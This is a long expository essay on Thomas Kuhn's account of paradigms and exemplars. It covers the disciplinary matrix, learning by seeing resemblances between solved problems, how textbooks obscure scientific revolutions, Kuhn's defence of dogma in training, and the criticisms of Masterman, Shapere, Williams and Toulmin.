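Kuhn gave his lecture "The Essential Tension" in Utah in 1959 and reprinted it in 1977 in a collection of the same title. The tension is between tradition and innovation, and according to Patton, Kuhn thought science could not operate without it. Educators generally prized divergent thinking, the habit of exploring many directions, but Kuhn defended textbook training because it produces convergent thinking, which leads people to the same answers. In the lecture he used the word "paradigms" for the solved problems that students imitate.

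The word *paradigm* came from grammar. Kindi explains in *Paradigm* that a grammar teacher's paradigms are the sample words that show how to conjugate a verb or decline a noun. A pupil who has learned *amo, amas, amat* can go on to *laudo, laudas, laudat* without stating any rule about Latin verbs. Kuhn thought that scientists rarely copy their paradigms this closely. In *Structure* he compared scientists to judges, who have to work out how an earlier decision applies in new circumstances.

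### Why Kuhn put examples before rules

In the fifth chapter of *Structure*, Kuhn argued that paradigms come before rules. He found it fairly easy to identify the standard solved problems of a past science, because they recurred in its textbooks, lectures and laboratory exercises. The rules its members had followed were much harder to find. Any rule he wrote down seemed slightly too strong, and he was almost sure that some members would have rejected it. He concluded that scientists can agree that Newton or Maxwell permanently solved a set of problems and still disagree about what makes the solution good.

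He also appealed to how scientists learn. Scientists announce a new theory together with applications, and textbook writers repeat those applications or similar ones, so nobody meets a theory by itself. Kuhn thought a student of mechanics learns what "force" and "mass" mean less from the definitions than from using the words to solve problems. The problems become harder and less familiar on the way to a doctorate, but students still model their solutions on earlier achievements. He added that working scientists are little better than laypeople at describing the foundations of their own field.

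Kuhn argued that scientists debate proper methods mostly before a field has a paradigm or when its paradigm is in trouble, as physicists did during the change to quantum mechanics. He took the lack of such debates at other times as a sign that scientists were not relying on rules. He also used this idea to explain small revolutions. Physical scientists learn the same laws of quantum mechanics, but some go on to study its applications to molecules and others to solids. A change in one set of applications can be a revolution for one specialty while the rest of the profession hardly notices.

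The argument from the historian's difficulties is the weakest of these, because scientists might follow rules they can't state, as fluent speakers do with grammar. Kuhn considered this but saw little reason to believe it, since he thought he could explain successful research without hidden rules. But he then needed to say what the student learns instead, and in 1962 he said little beyond Wittgenstein's remarks about games. Isaac calls the treatment "philosophically undermotivated", which is fair for the chapter as first published.

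### Masterman, Shapere and the disciplinary matrix

Kuhn's critics first had to work out what he meant by a paradigm. Margaret Masterman of the Cambridge Language Research Unit counted twenty-one senses of the word in his work. Her chapter appeared in the proceedings of a 1965 London colloquium, which Lakatos and Musgrave (1970) edited as *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. She sorted the senses into three groups, and UIA's encyclopedia entry *Paradigm* gives examples of each. Metaphysical paradigms include a set of beliefs, a myth and a new way of seeing. Sociological paradigms include a recognized scientific achievement and an accepted judicial decision. Artefact or construct paradigms are things that people can use, such as an actual textbook.

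Masterman, a sympathetic critic, thought the third group mattered most. In *The Nature of a Paradigm* she argued that a paradigm can function "when the theory is not there", because it is a device for solving puzzles. In a passage that the blog Vridar (2022) quotes, she wrote that Kuhn never equates a paradigm with a theory in any of his main senses, and that even a single piece of apparatus can be a paradigm. Priestley's nitric oxide test for air fits her description well, since chemists could use it to compare samples whatever they thought about phlogiston.

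In a 1964 review, the American philosopher Dudley Shapere complained that the word "paradigm" covered too much to explain anything in particular. He also asked how historians can know that two scientists share a paradigm if nobody can put it fully into words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he emphasized the relativist implications of Kuhn's account too.

Kuhn called both critics particularly cogent and answered them in a postscript that he wrote in 1969 for a Japanese translation of *Structure*. He put Masterman's count of the meanings of "paradigm" at twenty-two and blamed most of the variety on careless style. He had sometimes called Newton's laws a paradigm and sometimes part of one. He admitted that two meanings would remain even after the style was corrected. He also admitted that he had reasoned in a circle by defining a paradigm as what a community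 shares and a community as the people who share a paradigm. He proposed to identify the community first, from its members' degrees, journals, conferences and citations, and then ask what they share. He expected to find many groups of about a hundred people.

He named what such a group shares its disciplinary matrix, and described four kinds of component.

| Component | What it is | Kuhn's examples |
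|---|---|---|
| Symbolic generalizations | Expressions that members use without question and can easily put into logical or mathematical form | f = ma; "action equals reaction" |
| Models | Beliefs about what the world contains, and also mere analogies | Heat is the motion of a body's parts; gas molecules behave like tiny billiard balls |
| Values | Standards for judging predictions and whole theories | Predictions should be accurate; theories should be simple and consistent |
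| Exemplars | Solved problems that show members how to solve others | The inclined plane; the conical pendulum; planetary orbits |

Kuhn did not think members had to agree equally about all four. In the early nineteenth century, chemists shared Dalton's laws of combining proportions while disagreeing, sometimes bitterly, about whether atoms existed. Members can also share a value and apply it differently. Einstein found the inconsistencies of early quantum theory intolerable, while Niels Bohr expected ordinary research to remove them. Kuhn thought this variation useful because it spreads the risk. In his view, science would stop if every scientist treated every anomaly as a crisis, and would stand still if none ever did.

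Some symbolic generalizations are both laws and definitions. Ohm's law, for example, could be right only if physicists changed what they meant by "current" and "resistance", and Kuhn thought this explained why so many of them opposed it. By contrast, when physicists learned that the heat a current produces in a wire depends on the resistance and the square of the current, they already knew what "heat", "current" and "resistance" meant.

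His reply meets Shapere's complaint about vagueness. It is harder to know whether two scientists share an exemplar, because they may draw different lessons from the same worked problem. Kuhn's evidence was indirect. He pointed out that specialists usually understand one another and often agree on how to set up a new problem.

### One law, three equations

Kuhn called the paradigm as shared example "the most novel and least understood aspect" of his book. Philosophers had usually assumed that a student learns a theory and some rules for applying it, and then does problems for practice. Kuhn thought this was true only later in a student's training. He argued that a beginner learns about nature by doing problems, and that without those problems the laws have little content.

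His main example is Newton's second law, f = ma, which states that force equals mass times acceleration. Physicists all accept the formula, but someone who only heard them repeat it would not know what they count as a force in a given situation. Nor do physicists usually calculate with the formula as it stands. Kuhn called it a law-sketch, which they rewrite for each kind of problem. For a body in free fall it becomes

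mg = m d²s/dt²

Here s is the distance fallen and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The only force is the body's weight, mg, and the mass cancels, so everything falls with the same acceleration. For a simple pendulum, a small weight on a light string of length l, the law becomes

mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

Two forces now act on the weight, gravity and the pull of the string. The string pulls at right angles to the motion, so it doesn't change the speed, and only the part of gravity that points along the arc appears in the equation. The student also has to measure acceleration along the arc, using the angle θ. When two weights hang on springs and a further spring joins them, the law becomes two equations, and the first is

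m₁ d²s₁/dt² + k₁s₁ = k₂(s₂ − s₁ + d)

The k's are the stiffnesses of the springs and the s's are the displacements of the weights. The constant d allows for any stretch in the joining spring when both displacements are zero. One weight's motion now depends on the other's position, a dependence that does not appear in f = ma. Kuhn added that the version for a gyroscope looks even less like f = ma.

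In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* (1974), Kuhn gave two reasons for rejecting the idea that f = ma is just shorthand for a long list of such equations. Physicists would still need some way to tell which equation on the list suits the problem in front of them. They can also often agree on the right equation for a problem that none of them has seen before, and the list could not include that equation.

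He found a clue to how they manage this in a familiar complaint from physics students, who often say that they have read a chapter and understood it perfectly but can't do the problems at the end. According to Kuhn, they nearly always have trouble setting up the equations. They get past it when they see, alone or with a teacher's help, that the new problem is like one they have already solved. They can then use the symbols as they did before, and only the calculation is left. Kuhn thought that the ability to see such resemblances was the main thing students gain from doing problems. He held that they can recognize this similarity relation without any rule specifying how the problems are alike.

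### From Galileo's ramp to Bernoulli's jet

Kuhn argued that researchers work in the same way, and offered a chain of three solutions from the history of mechanics as an example. In the first, Galileo found that a ball rolling down a slope gains just enough speed to climb back to its original height on a second slope of any steepness, if nothing slows it down. He learned to see the rolling ball as like a pendulum with all its weight at one point, which also rises as far as it fell.

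In the seventeenth century the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens studied pendulums whose weight is spread out, such as a swinging rod. A short pendulum swings faster than a long one, but the parts of a rod have to swing together, so the upper parts speed up the lower ones and the lower parts slow down the upper ones. Huygens imagined the rod as a row of Galileo's point pendulums whose bonds could break at any moment. After the break each piece would rise as high as its speed allowed, and he assumed that their common center of gravity would rise as far as the rod's had fallen.

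This assumption is enough to calculate how the rod swings. Suppose someone hangs a uniform rod one meter long by its end and pulls it aside until its center is 10 centimeters above its lowest position. When the rod swings through the bottom, each piece has a speed proportional to its distance x from the pivot. The height a piece can reach is proportional to the square of its speed, so each piece would rise by some constant times x². The average of x² along the rod is one-third, and the average rise has to be 10 centimeters, so the constant is 30 centimeters. The free end would rise 30 centimeters, and a piece in the middle only 7.5.

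But the free end fell only 20 centimeters, and the middle fell 10. A piece x meters from the pivot falls 20x centimeters and rises 30x² centimeters, and the two are equal when x is two-thirds, or about 0.67. The piece at that point therefore moves just as it would on a string of its own. The same reasoning works at every stage of the swing and for any starting height, so the rod has the same period as a simple pendulum 0.67 meters long.

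In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, treated water running out of a tank as another case of Huygens's pendulum. Kuhn describes him working out how far the center of gravity of all the water falls in a very short time, then imagining that every particle rises separately as high as its speed allows. Suppose the hole is 1.25 meters below the surface of a wide tank, and a gram of water escapes. The surface sinks slightly, as if someone had moved a gram of water from the top to the hole, a fall of 1.25 meters. The water in the tank hardly moves, so the gram in the jet must account for nearly all the matching rise. To climb 1.25 meters, it has to leave at the square root of 2 × 9.8 × 1.25, or about 4.95 meters per second.

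Kuhn calls this the "long-sought" speed, but Torricelli had stated the result in the 1640s by comparing the jet with a falling body. Bernoulli added a way to derive it from a general principle, which eighteenth-century writers called the principle of *vis viva* (living force) and expressed as "Actual descent equals potential ascent". The same statement applies to the ball, the rod and the jet.

A critic could therefore say that the principle solved the problems and the resemblances were just aids to discovery. Kuhn answered that the sentence stating the principle is almost useless alone. A modern physics student understands it because she can already solve the three problems by other methods. Someone who had never met them would not know what counts as a descent or an ascent, and nothing in the sentence suggests breaking a rod into imaginary pieces. Kuhn's answer is persuasive about Huygens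 and Bernoulli but less informative about students. Bernoulli had to find the resemblance himself, whereas a student usually knows that the problem at the end of the chapter belongs with the examples in it.

### Swans, geese and ducks

Kuhn thought scientific examples were too complicated to show how people learn to see a resemblance, so in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* he imagined a small boy, Johnny, walking through a zoo with his father. Johnny can already recognize birds, and his father points to one and says it is a swan. Soon Johnny points to what he thinks is another swan, but his father tells him it's a goose. Johnny gets the next swan right, then calls a duck a goose. After a few more corrections, he can name the birds as well as his father can.

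Johnny still couldn't say what a swan is, but he has learned that the birds come in three separate groups and that he is unlikely to see one halfway between a swan and a goose. If he has also noticed that only the geese hiss and bite, he knows something useful about how to behave.

Kuhn pictured each bird as a point on a map, with similar birds close together. At the start of the walk the points are mixed up, and by the end they form three clusters. He was writing a computer program based on a similar idea, which turned strings of digits into positions in a space. Given the correct groupings, it could adjust itself until the strings in each group lay close together.

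A philosopher might try to replace Johnny's ability to recognize birds with rules by drawing a boundary around each cluster. If the boundaries are tight, the next slightly unusual swan will fall outside all of them, though Johnny would have recognized it. If they are wide enough to fill most of the space between clusters, a bird midway between a swan and a goose will get a name, and Johnny will lose the information that no such birds exist. Boundaries somewhere in between work for a while, but each new swan may change the shape of its cluster and require someone to redraw the boundary. Kuhn concluded that Johnny would lose some of what he had learned and gain nothing in return.

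Kuhn still saw a use for rules. If Johnny had seen birds that ranged gradually from swan to goose, he would have needed a definition to separate them. A generalization such as "all swans are white" can also save time, although it fails in Australia, which has black swans.

The comparison with physics is loose. Johnny can see how the birds differ, but a swinging rod and a leaking tank look nothing alike. Their resemblance becomes clear only after someone describes both in terms of falling and rising, which takes words and mathematics. Kuhn conceded that people rarely learn anything with so little use of general statements. The zoo example makes it plausible that someone can learn from examples without criteria, but not that physics students mostly learn this way.

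### Whether rules could do the same work

Kuhn accepted that a philosopher could probably write rules that fit everything a scientific community has done so far. But he argued that different rules could fit that work and still disagree about the next problem. Suppose physicists have always measured voltage and current in the usual ways, and the philosopher wants a rule for resistance. He could define it as voltage divided by current, or as whatever is measured by a Wheatstone bridge, an instrument that compares an unknown resistance with known ones. Then someone applies a higher voltage than anyone has used before and finds that the ratio of voltage to current changes. Under the first rule Ohm's law can't fail, so the experimenter has discovered that resistance varies with voltage, while under the second he has discovered that the law breaks down. Physicists following different rules would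 therefore investigate different things.

This proves that two rules can fit the same past cases and still give different answers in a new one, but not that examples do any better. Physicists who had learned Ohm's law from solved problems would also have to decide what to say about the high-voltage result, and their old problems might not settle it. Kuhn's argument is strongest where trained people agree about a new case without discussion.

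The claim that students have no rule for writing f = ma for a particular problem also needs some qualification. Mechanics teachers do give procedures, such as drawing the body by itself and marking every force on it. Joseph-Louis Lagrange's eighteenth-century method goes further. The student chooses coordinates, writes down the kinetic and potential energy, and differentiates in a fixed way. The same steps produce the equations for free fall, the pendulum and the coupled springs. Choosing the coordinates and identifying the energies still takes some judgment, but a plain pendulum requires little, so in that case a rule can replace most of what Kuhn attributed to recognizing resemblances between problems.

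Several critics, including Shapere and Israel Scheffler, thought that Kuhn made science subjective or irrational. Kuhn replied that the resemblances he meant are not private hunches, because a group has tested them over time and newcomers acquire them through training. He also thought that the brain must recognize them by some lawful process, which scientists might one day describe completely. But he denied that students consult a list of criteria, or that anyone could substitute such a list without changing what the group knows. His own computer program, for example, followed explicit instructions, but its users gave it no definition of the groups it learned to separate. Kuhn's claim is therefore narrower and more defensible than the slogan that examples replace rules.

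Philosophers still disagree about how sharply Kuhn opposed examples to rules. Alexander Bird reads him as contrasting the two. Kindi, in *The Kuhnian Straw Man*, objects that someone who follows an exemplar is following rules that the exemplar sets, though these rules need not be stated. She reads Kuhn as rejecting only rules that are supposed to tell scientists what to do before they have seen them applied. Kuhn's text gives some support to both readings. He wrote in a single sentence that rules derive from paradigms, which supports Kindi, and that paradigms can guide research even without rules, which supports Bird.

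### What makes two problems alike

Any two things are alike in some respect, so saying that a pendulum resembles a ball on a slope tells us little unless we know in what respect. Kuhn refused to specify one. He argued that if someone could state the respect, students could learn that statement instead, and the solved problems would only be practice. He did allow people to look for criteria after they had seen the resemblance. But this leaves it unclear what makes a resemblance good or bad, other than the group's success with it.

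The phlogiston chemists saw that a metal turning to powder in a furnace was like wood burning, and Lavoisier agreed, though he explained both differently. Their theory was wrong, but the resemblance they had learned to see was useful and outlasted it. Masterman could have cited this in support of her view. It fits Kuhn's view less well, because he expected a revolution to change which things scientists see as alike.

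Ronald Giere, an American philosopher of science, gave a more definite answer in *Explaining Science* (1988), after looking at how mechanics textbooks present their subject. He described a theory as a collection of families of models. One family contains the models in which a force pulls an object back in proportion to its distance from its rest position, as an ideal spring does. A scientist claims that a real thing resembles a model in certain respects and to a certain degree. A pendulum does not quite fit this family, because its restoring force depends on the sine of the angle instead of the angle itself. But at 10 degrees the sine and the angle differ by only half a percent, so a teacher can say exactly how the pendulum is like a spring and how far the likeness extends. Giere's account helps a physicist check a resemblance, but it does not explain how a student comes to think of a spring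 while looking at a pendulum.

In "Normal Science: From Logic to Case-Based and Model-Based Reasoning" (2003), Thomas Nickles connected exemplars with case-based reasoning, a computing method in which a program stores solved cases, finds the one closest to a new problem and adapts its solution. Such programs work from examples in an orderly way that anyone can inspect, so they are a good answer to critics who thought that learning from examples must be mysterious. But a program can find the closest case only if it has some measure of closeness, and whoever sets up that measure has to decide what makes cases similar, which is the question Kuhn told philosophers not to ask.

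In *The Cognitive Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (2006), Hanne Andersen, Peter Barker and Xiang Chen draw on the psychology of concepts to represent a concept as a frame, a set of attributes that can each take several values. In an old classification of birds, for example, the attributes include the beak and the foot. Water birds have round beaks and webbed feet, and land birds have pointed beaks and clawed feet. The frame records which combinations people expect, and the South American screamer, which has a pointed beak and webbed feet, does not fit. A frame of this kind makes explicit Johnny's knowledge that there are no swan-geese. Naming the features that matter makes the account clearer, but it also comes close to the criteria Kuhn wanted to do without. Experiments are needed to show how far such accounts apply to physics students, and since Kuhn wrote, psychologists have studied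 how students sort problems.

### Paradigms as something scientists do

Much of this debate rests on the assumption that a paradigm is a piece of knowledge, which some of Kuhn's defenders consider his critics' mistake. Patton objects to philosophers who treat a paradigm as a background theory and then ask how scientists test it. In her view a theory is closed, because it consists of statements that are true or false. Newton's *Principia* could be a paradigm because it also introduced a way of working that others could learn and extend. She imagines a scientist who has learned that a battery must contain fluid, and who therefore looks past a stack of dry cells and reports that there are no batteries in the room. A real scientist would probably learn quickly, but the example shows that in Patton's account training affects what people do in a laboratory as well as what they believe.

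Kindi thinks that Kuhn moved attention from science as theory to science as practice. On this view, a concept is a way of using a word, which people learn by imitating examples, so understanding "force" means being able to use it in new problems. A student who seems to understand a chapter but can't do the exercises has therefore not fully understood it.

Kindi also argues that Kuhn did not intend his scheme of normal science, crisis and revolution as a generalization from history. She compares it to a yardstick laid against the facts to bring out certain features, so historians who find episodes that don't match have not refuted it. Kuhn later said that he and his colleagues had overemphasized the empirical side of their work. This defense may protect the scheme, but it does much less to protect his claim about exemplars. When Kuhn wrote that students mainly gain an ability to see resemblances,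 he was describing what happens to people who work through physics problems, and he could have been wrong. His evidence was what students regularly reported and what he remembered as a former physics student and a historian, and he ran no experiments.

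## How textbooks hide scientific revolutions, and the first objections (1962–1979)

Kuhn thought that the textbooks used to teach students to solve problems also mislead them about the past. He had deliberately chosen familiar examples for *Structure*, and he knew that people usually regarded most of them as additions to knowledge rather than revolutions. In the eleventh chapter, "The Invisibility of Revolutions", he used his argument about textbooks to explain why.

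### Why textbook authors leave revolutions out

According to Kuhn, textbooks can describe the theories a scientific community currently accepts without explaining how scientists came to accept them. Authors have to rewrite the books after each revolution, as they have done more than once in optics. In the eighteenth century, physicists learned from Newton's *Opticks* that light consists of particles of matter, and they looked for the pressure those particles should exert on solid bodies. After the work of Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel in the early nineteenth century, textbooks described light as a wave. By the time Kuhn was writing, they described it as photons, which behave in some ways like waves and in others like particles. Readers who had not lived through these changes would learn only the latest theory.

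Textbook authors then put a little history back, usually in an introductory chapter or in scattered references to great scientists. Kuhn thought they mentioned only work that looks like a contribution to the problems in the book, so earlier scientists seem to have worked on today's questions by today's standards. Students come to feel part of a long tradition that Kuhn thought had never existed. He blamed this impression partly on distortion and partly on selection, so an author can create it without making a false statement.

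The order of the material also misleads readers. Textbooks introduce experiments, laws and theories one at a time because that is the quickest way to teach them. Kuhn did not object to this as a teaching method, but he thought readers would conclude that scientists had also found these things one at a time, like builders adding bricks to a wall. This problem is harder to fix than the historical errors, because an editor could correct every date and attribution in a chemistry textbook and the sequence of chapters would still suggest steady accumulation.

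The law of constant composition shows what Kuhn meant. Students learn it as an experimental finding that a compound always contains the same elements in the same proportions by weight. But around 1800 the French chemists Joseph Proust and Claude-Louis Berthollet could not settle their argument about it by experiment, because they disagreed about what a compound was. Berthollet counted solutions, whose composition varies, as compounds, while Proust called them mixtures. John Dalton's atomic theory later made fixed proportions part of what chemists meant by a chemical reaction, so no single set of measurements could overturn the law. A textbook that lists the law as a fact that chemists discovered leaves out this change.

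Kuhn admitted that people in every field tend to write history backward from the present. He thought scientists did it more because their results do not seem to depend on how anyone reached them, and because their current theories seem so secure. In his last chapter he added that the winners of a revolution naturally regard the outcome as progress and are well placed to make their students see it the same way. He thought the comparison with the rewritten history in George Orwell's *1984* was not entirely out of place. Scientists lose some things in a revolution and tend not to notice. For example, the phlogiston chemists had an explanation of why metals are so much alike, a question that Lavoisier's followers stopped asking in the nineteenth century. Philosophers now use the term "Kuhn loss" for a success of an older theory that its replacement at first cannot match. Textbook authors have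 little reason to mention a question that scientists no longer ask.

Kuhn had made a related complaint in a 1961 article on measurement. Physics textbooks contain tables that look like tests of the theory because they compare predicted values with measured ones. According to Wang's *A Research on Kuhn's Theory of Science Textbooks* (2020), Kuhn thought the tables instead show students how close an agreement the profession considers reasonable. No textbook author includes a table meant to cast doubt on the theory being taught. Kuhn concluded that students accept the theory on the authority of the author and the profession, whatever the tables show.

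### Dalton, Newton and Boyle

Kuhn rests a large claim on three examples of rewritten history, so they are worth checking. One is about Dalton, who was a meteorologist before he was a chemist. Dalton wanted to know why a mixture of gases stays evenly mixed, and he thought the relative sizes and weights of the gases' atoms would explain it. He turned to chemical reactions to work these out, assuming that atoms combine one to one or in some other simple whole-number ratio.

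The assumption gave chemists a new way to read old results. They had recorded that the two oxides of carbon contain 56 and 72 percent oxygen by weight, two figures with no obvious connection. But 56 parts of oxygen to 44 of carbon is about 1.3 to 1, and 72 parts to 28 is about 2.6 to 1, so the second oxide has twice as much oxygen for the same amount of carbon. Other results fitted less well. Proust's figures for the two oxides of copper gave a ratio of 1.47 to 1 where Dalton's theory required 2 to 1, and Kuhn says that chemists needed almost another generation to make the measurements agree with the theory.

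Kuhn wrote that Dalton left three incompatible accounts of his discovery, all of which make him seem interested from early on in the proportions in which elements combine. Kuhn relied on a 1956 article by the historian Leonard Nash. He traced the theory to Dalton's work on mixed gases, as did Arnold Thackray, who reexamined the evidence in 1966. Kuhn was right about this route but exaggerated how far Dalton had hidden it, because not every account leaves it out. In notes for his 1810 London lectures, which Henry Roscoe and Arthur Harden published in 1896, Dalton says that his interest in the weather led him to wonder how a mixture of gases could be uniform, and that this led him to the weights of atoms. He did get the date wrong. He put an important step in 1805, but his notebook already has a table of atomic weights from September 1803.

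The example of Newton holds up better. In the *Principia*, Newton wrote that Galileo had used the first two laws of motion to discover that the distance a body falls varies with the square of the time. Galileo did find this relationship. A body that falls one unit of distance in the first second will have fallen four units after two seconds and nine after three. But he derived it from a definition of uniform acceleration, in which a body gains equal amounts of speed in equal times, and one of his characters in *Two New Sciences* (1638) declines to discuss what causes the acceleration. Newton derived it from a constant force that adds the same amount of speed every second. The two men reached the same result by answering different questions. I. Bernard Cohen, a historian of science at Harvard, studied Newton's remark in 1967 and also held that Newton had credited Galileo with laws he did not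 have.

Kuhn's last example is the only one he took from textbooks. He wrote that elementary chemistry textbooks almost always trace the idea of a chemical element to Robert Boyle's *The Sceptical Chymist* (1661), which contains a definition close to the modern one. But Boyle said he meant by elements what "those chymists that speak plainest" meant by principles. According to Kuhn, Boyle gave the definition only to argue that elements do not exist. This is a little too strong, because the sceptical speaker in Boyle's dialogue says he questions whether such bodies exist. But Kuhn is right on the main point, that Boyle was repeating a traditional definition in order to challenge it.

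Kuhn called the mistake trivial in itself, but he worried that it makes concepts look like things scientists invent one by one. The wording of the definition of an element had hardly changed since Aristotle, but chemists had changed how they decided in the laboratory whether something was an element. Kuhn credited Boyle with leading one of these changes and cited Marie Boas's 1958 book about him. Later research has made Boyle look less like a founder than Kuhn suggested. In *Atoms and Alchemy* (2006), William Newman showed how much of Boyle's experimental case for particles came from Daniel Sennert, a German physician of the previous generation.

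These examples support Kuhn's view that scientists misremember the past, but they are weak evidence about textbooks. Dalton was describing his own work, and Newton was writing the *Principia* during the revolution he is famous for. Kuhn conceded that such cases show only the beginnings of a rewriting that textbook authors finish later. Even for Boyle, he named no textbook. The chapter's footnotes cite historians, Newton and Galileo, so a reader cannot tell how many chemistry textbooks Kuhn had looked at before writing "almost always". Researchers have since counted how much history modern textbooks contain.

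Kuhn argued that readers do not see scientific revolutions because textbooks are biased. But textbooks would look much the same if science had really grown by accumulation. Kuhn therefore needs other evidence that scientists' questions changed, and he provides better evidence for Galileo and Newton than for Boyle.

### Why science textbooks agree with one another

Kuhn thought that physics students almost never came across textbooks with different accounts of motion. Such a difference might have made them wonder about the subject's history. In a passage of "The Essential Tension" that Badino and Navarro quote, he says that textbooks competing for the same course differ mainly in level and in teaching details. One introduction to mechanics may use calculus and another avoid it, but both will teach f = ma. In many of the social sciences, by contrast, he thought that competing textbooks take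 different approaches to the same problems.

In the last chapter of *Structure*, Kuhn compared training in different fields. Painters and composers learn mainly from the works of earlier artists. Students of history, philosophy and the social sciences use textbooks, but they also read classics and recent research, so they keep meeting rival solutions that they have to judge for themselves. Students of natural science depend on textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate school. Kuhn asked why a physics student should read Newton, Faraday, Einstein or Schrödinger when a modern textbook explains their results more briefly and precisely. He considered this a real advantage, but he also noted its effect on the science graduates who came to him to study history. They often became his best students, but at first they were the most frustrating, because they knew "the right answers" and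 found it hard to take an older theory on its own terms.

The evidence from other subjects is mixed. Wang cites Mary Smyth, who found that introductory psychology textbook writers are confident about biology, physiology and statistics but more tentative about psychology itself. This agrees with Kuhn's contrast between natural and social science, although both ways of writing appear in the same books. Wang also cites Marga Vicedo, who found that some recent psychology textbooks explore new knowledge much as journal articles do. Kuhn's account of uniformity probably describes American physics teaching in the 1940s and 1950s quite well. Badino and Navarro think he almost certainly based his view of textbooks on his own training, and they object that he seems to generalize from modern Western university education to all times and places.

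### Books that Kuhn did not expect to be uniform

Kuhn himself set limits to the argument. He thought classics had served the same purpose as textbooks before textbooks became popular, and he named Aristotle's *Physica*, Ptolemy's *Almagest*, Newton's *Principia* and *Opticks*, Franklin's book on electricity, Lavoisier's *Chemistry* and Charles Lyell's *Geology*. These authors were announcing new science, and several argued openly with their opponents, so there is no reason to expect them to hide a revolution.

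Kuhn thought that books from a pre-paradigm period could hardly agree in the way that modern textbooks do, because their authors wrote partly against other schools. In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were nearly as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. One group considered attraction, and the production of electricity by rubbing, to be the basic facts, and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another group gave attraction and repulsion equal importance. A third thought of electricity as a fluid that could run through conductors, but had trouble explaining several cases of attraction and repulsion.

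Kuhn also conceded in passing that long crises are "probably reflected in less rigid educational practice". If so, textbooks used during a crisis may be less uniform and more open about disagreement than his general account suggests. He gave no examples, but historians of early quantum theory later found some. The concession makes their evidence easier to reconcile with his general account, but it doesn't help him defend his statement that textbooks appear only after a revolution.

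### Why Kuhn defended dogma

In July 1961, Kuhn gave a paper called "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" at a symposium in Oxford on the history of science. It came out in 1963 in a volume edited by the historian Alistair Crombie. Kuhn argued that mature science depends on dogma. The title was provocative because people generally thought of dogma as the opposite of science.

According to Wang's summary of Kuhn's argument, scientists begin a project expecting a certain kind of result, though they seem to approach nature with open minds. When they don't get that result, they usually keep the theory and try to reconcile it with the observations. They acquire this confidence in the theory as students, from textbooks that contain the convictions their field shares. Anyone who wants to join the field has to accept these convictions, because they determine which problems are worth solving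 and what counts as a solution. Kuhn compared researchers to chess players, who try out moves without questioning the rules. He also compared a paradigm to a map that scientists need to explore nature but that may be wrong in places. Where it fails, they can discover something new.

In the paper, as quoted by Badino and Navarro, Kuhn says that science students rarely try research projects of their own, or read what scientists write for one another, until they are nearly ready to start a dissertation. He did not consider this a defect that better teachers would correct. In "The Essential Tension" he had already described textbook training as a way of producing "mental sets", fixed habits of seeing and tackling problems.

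Many educators disagreed with Kuhn about the value of narrow training. Kindi, in *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition*, cites the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who in 1950 blamed mass education for discouraging creativity by demanding conformity. Kuhn agreed that science needs new ideas, but he thought, for several reasons, that narrow training helps produce them.

Conviction makes people try things they would otherwise have no reason to try. In the early 1740s, several experimenters who believed that electricity was a fluid tried to collect it in a bottle, and at least two of them independently invented the Leyden jar, a device for storing electric charge. Kuhn doubted that anyone exploring at random would have invented it. Explaining the jar then became one of Franklin's main concerns, and his success was the most effective argument for his theory. The theory won acceptance even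 though neither he nor his followers could fully explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

Another reason is that researchers need firm expectations to be surprised by a failure. Someone who trusts a theory and works out its consequences precisely will notice when a measurement is slightly off. Kuhn thought that such researchers would also persist long enough to find out whether the trouble lay in their own work or in the theory. Their rigidity means they are not well prepared to find a fresh approach in a crisis, but he thought this was a problem for individuals rather than the community. The new idea usually comes from someone young or new to the field, and everyone else has a generation to accept it.

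According to Wang, Kuhn also pointed out that Copernicus's theory was technically simpler than Einstein's relativity, yet astronomers took more than a century to accept it, while physicists were using relativity within a few years. Kuhn thought scientific education and textbooks made the difference. This is weak evidence, because Einstein's contemporaries also had specialist journals, university departments and far better instruments, and they did not face the religious objections that Copernicus's followers did. Kuhn's argument about anomalies is better because it describes a mechanism. But it shows only that researchers need precise expectations, which they might get from a textbook that also explained the theory's rivals.

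### Objections to Kuhn's description

Philosophers raised most of the early objections. John Heilbron, a former student of Kuhn's, wrote that *Structure* "repelled the philosophers of science at which it was aimed" (quoted in Wray, *The Impact of The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*). Historians were friendlier at first. Mary Hesse praised *Structure* in the history journal *Isis* in 1963, but said the main question for historians was whether history could support Kuhn's interpretation.

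Some critics thought Kuhn had described science wrongly, and others thought he had described something real that teachers should not encourage. These objections often appear together but need different answers. Even if a survey of laboratories showed that Kuhn's account was accurate, critics could still object to the training he described. If his account was wrong, his defense of that training would lose much of its basis.

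L. Pearce Williams, a historian at Cornell, argued in the volume edited by Lakatos and Musgrave that nobody knew enough to say how most scientists work, because sociologists had not studied the question and historians had not studied enough cases. The English physicist Michael Faraday's published papers on electricity from the 1830s look like perfect normal science, with each step following from the one before. But Faraday's diary and letters show that he had been testing fundamental ideas about matter and force since 1821. Williams asked how many other scientists who look normal in print were "really revolutionaries at heart". His question also affects Kuhn's claim that textbooks make revolutions invisible. If research papers hide as much as textbooks do, a historian who compares the two will not find everything that the textbook authors left out.

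But Williams did not think the evidence favored Kuhn's opponents either. Between 1870 and 1900, spectroscopists spent most of their time mapping the light given off by each element more and more precisely, and hardly tried to refute anything.

Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher, questioned whether revolutions were as complete as Kuhn had said. He thought Kuhn had exaggerated both the role of dogma in science and the gulf between old and new theories. Many physicists whose careers stretched from 1890 to 1930 lived through the change from Newton's physics to Einstein's. If communication had broken down, they should have noticed, but many could say afterwards why they had changed their minds. Toulmin suggested that conceptual changes come in all sizes and that small ones happen constantly. If he is right, textbooks hide less than Kuhn claimed. A textbook that describes the growth of a science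 as a series of additions still leaves out the arguments, but its picture of the overall shape of that growth is less false.

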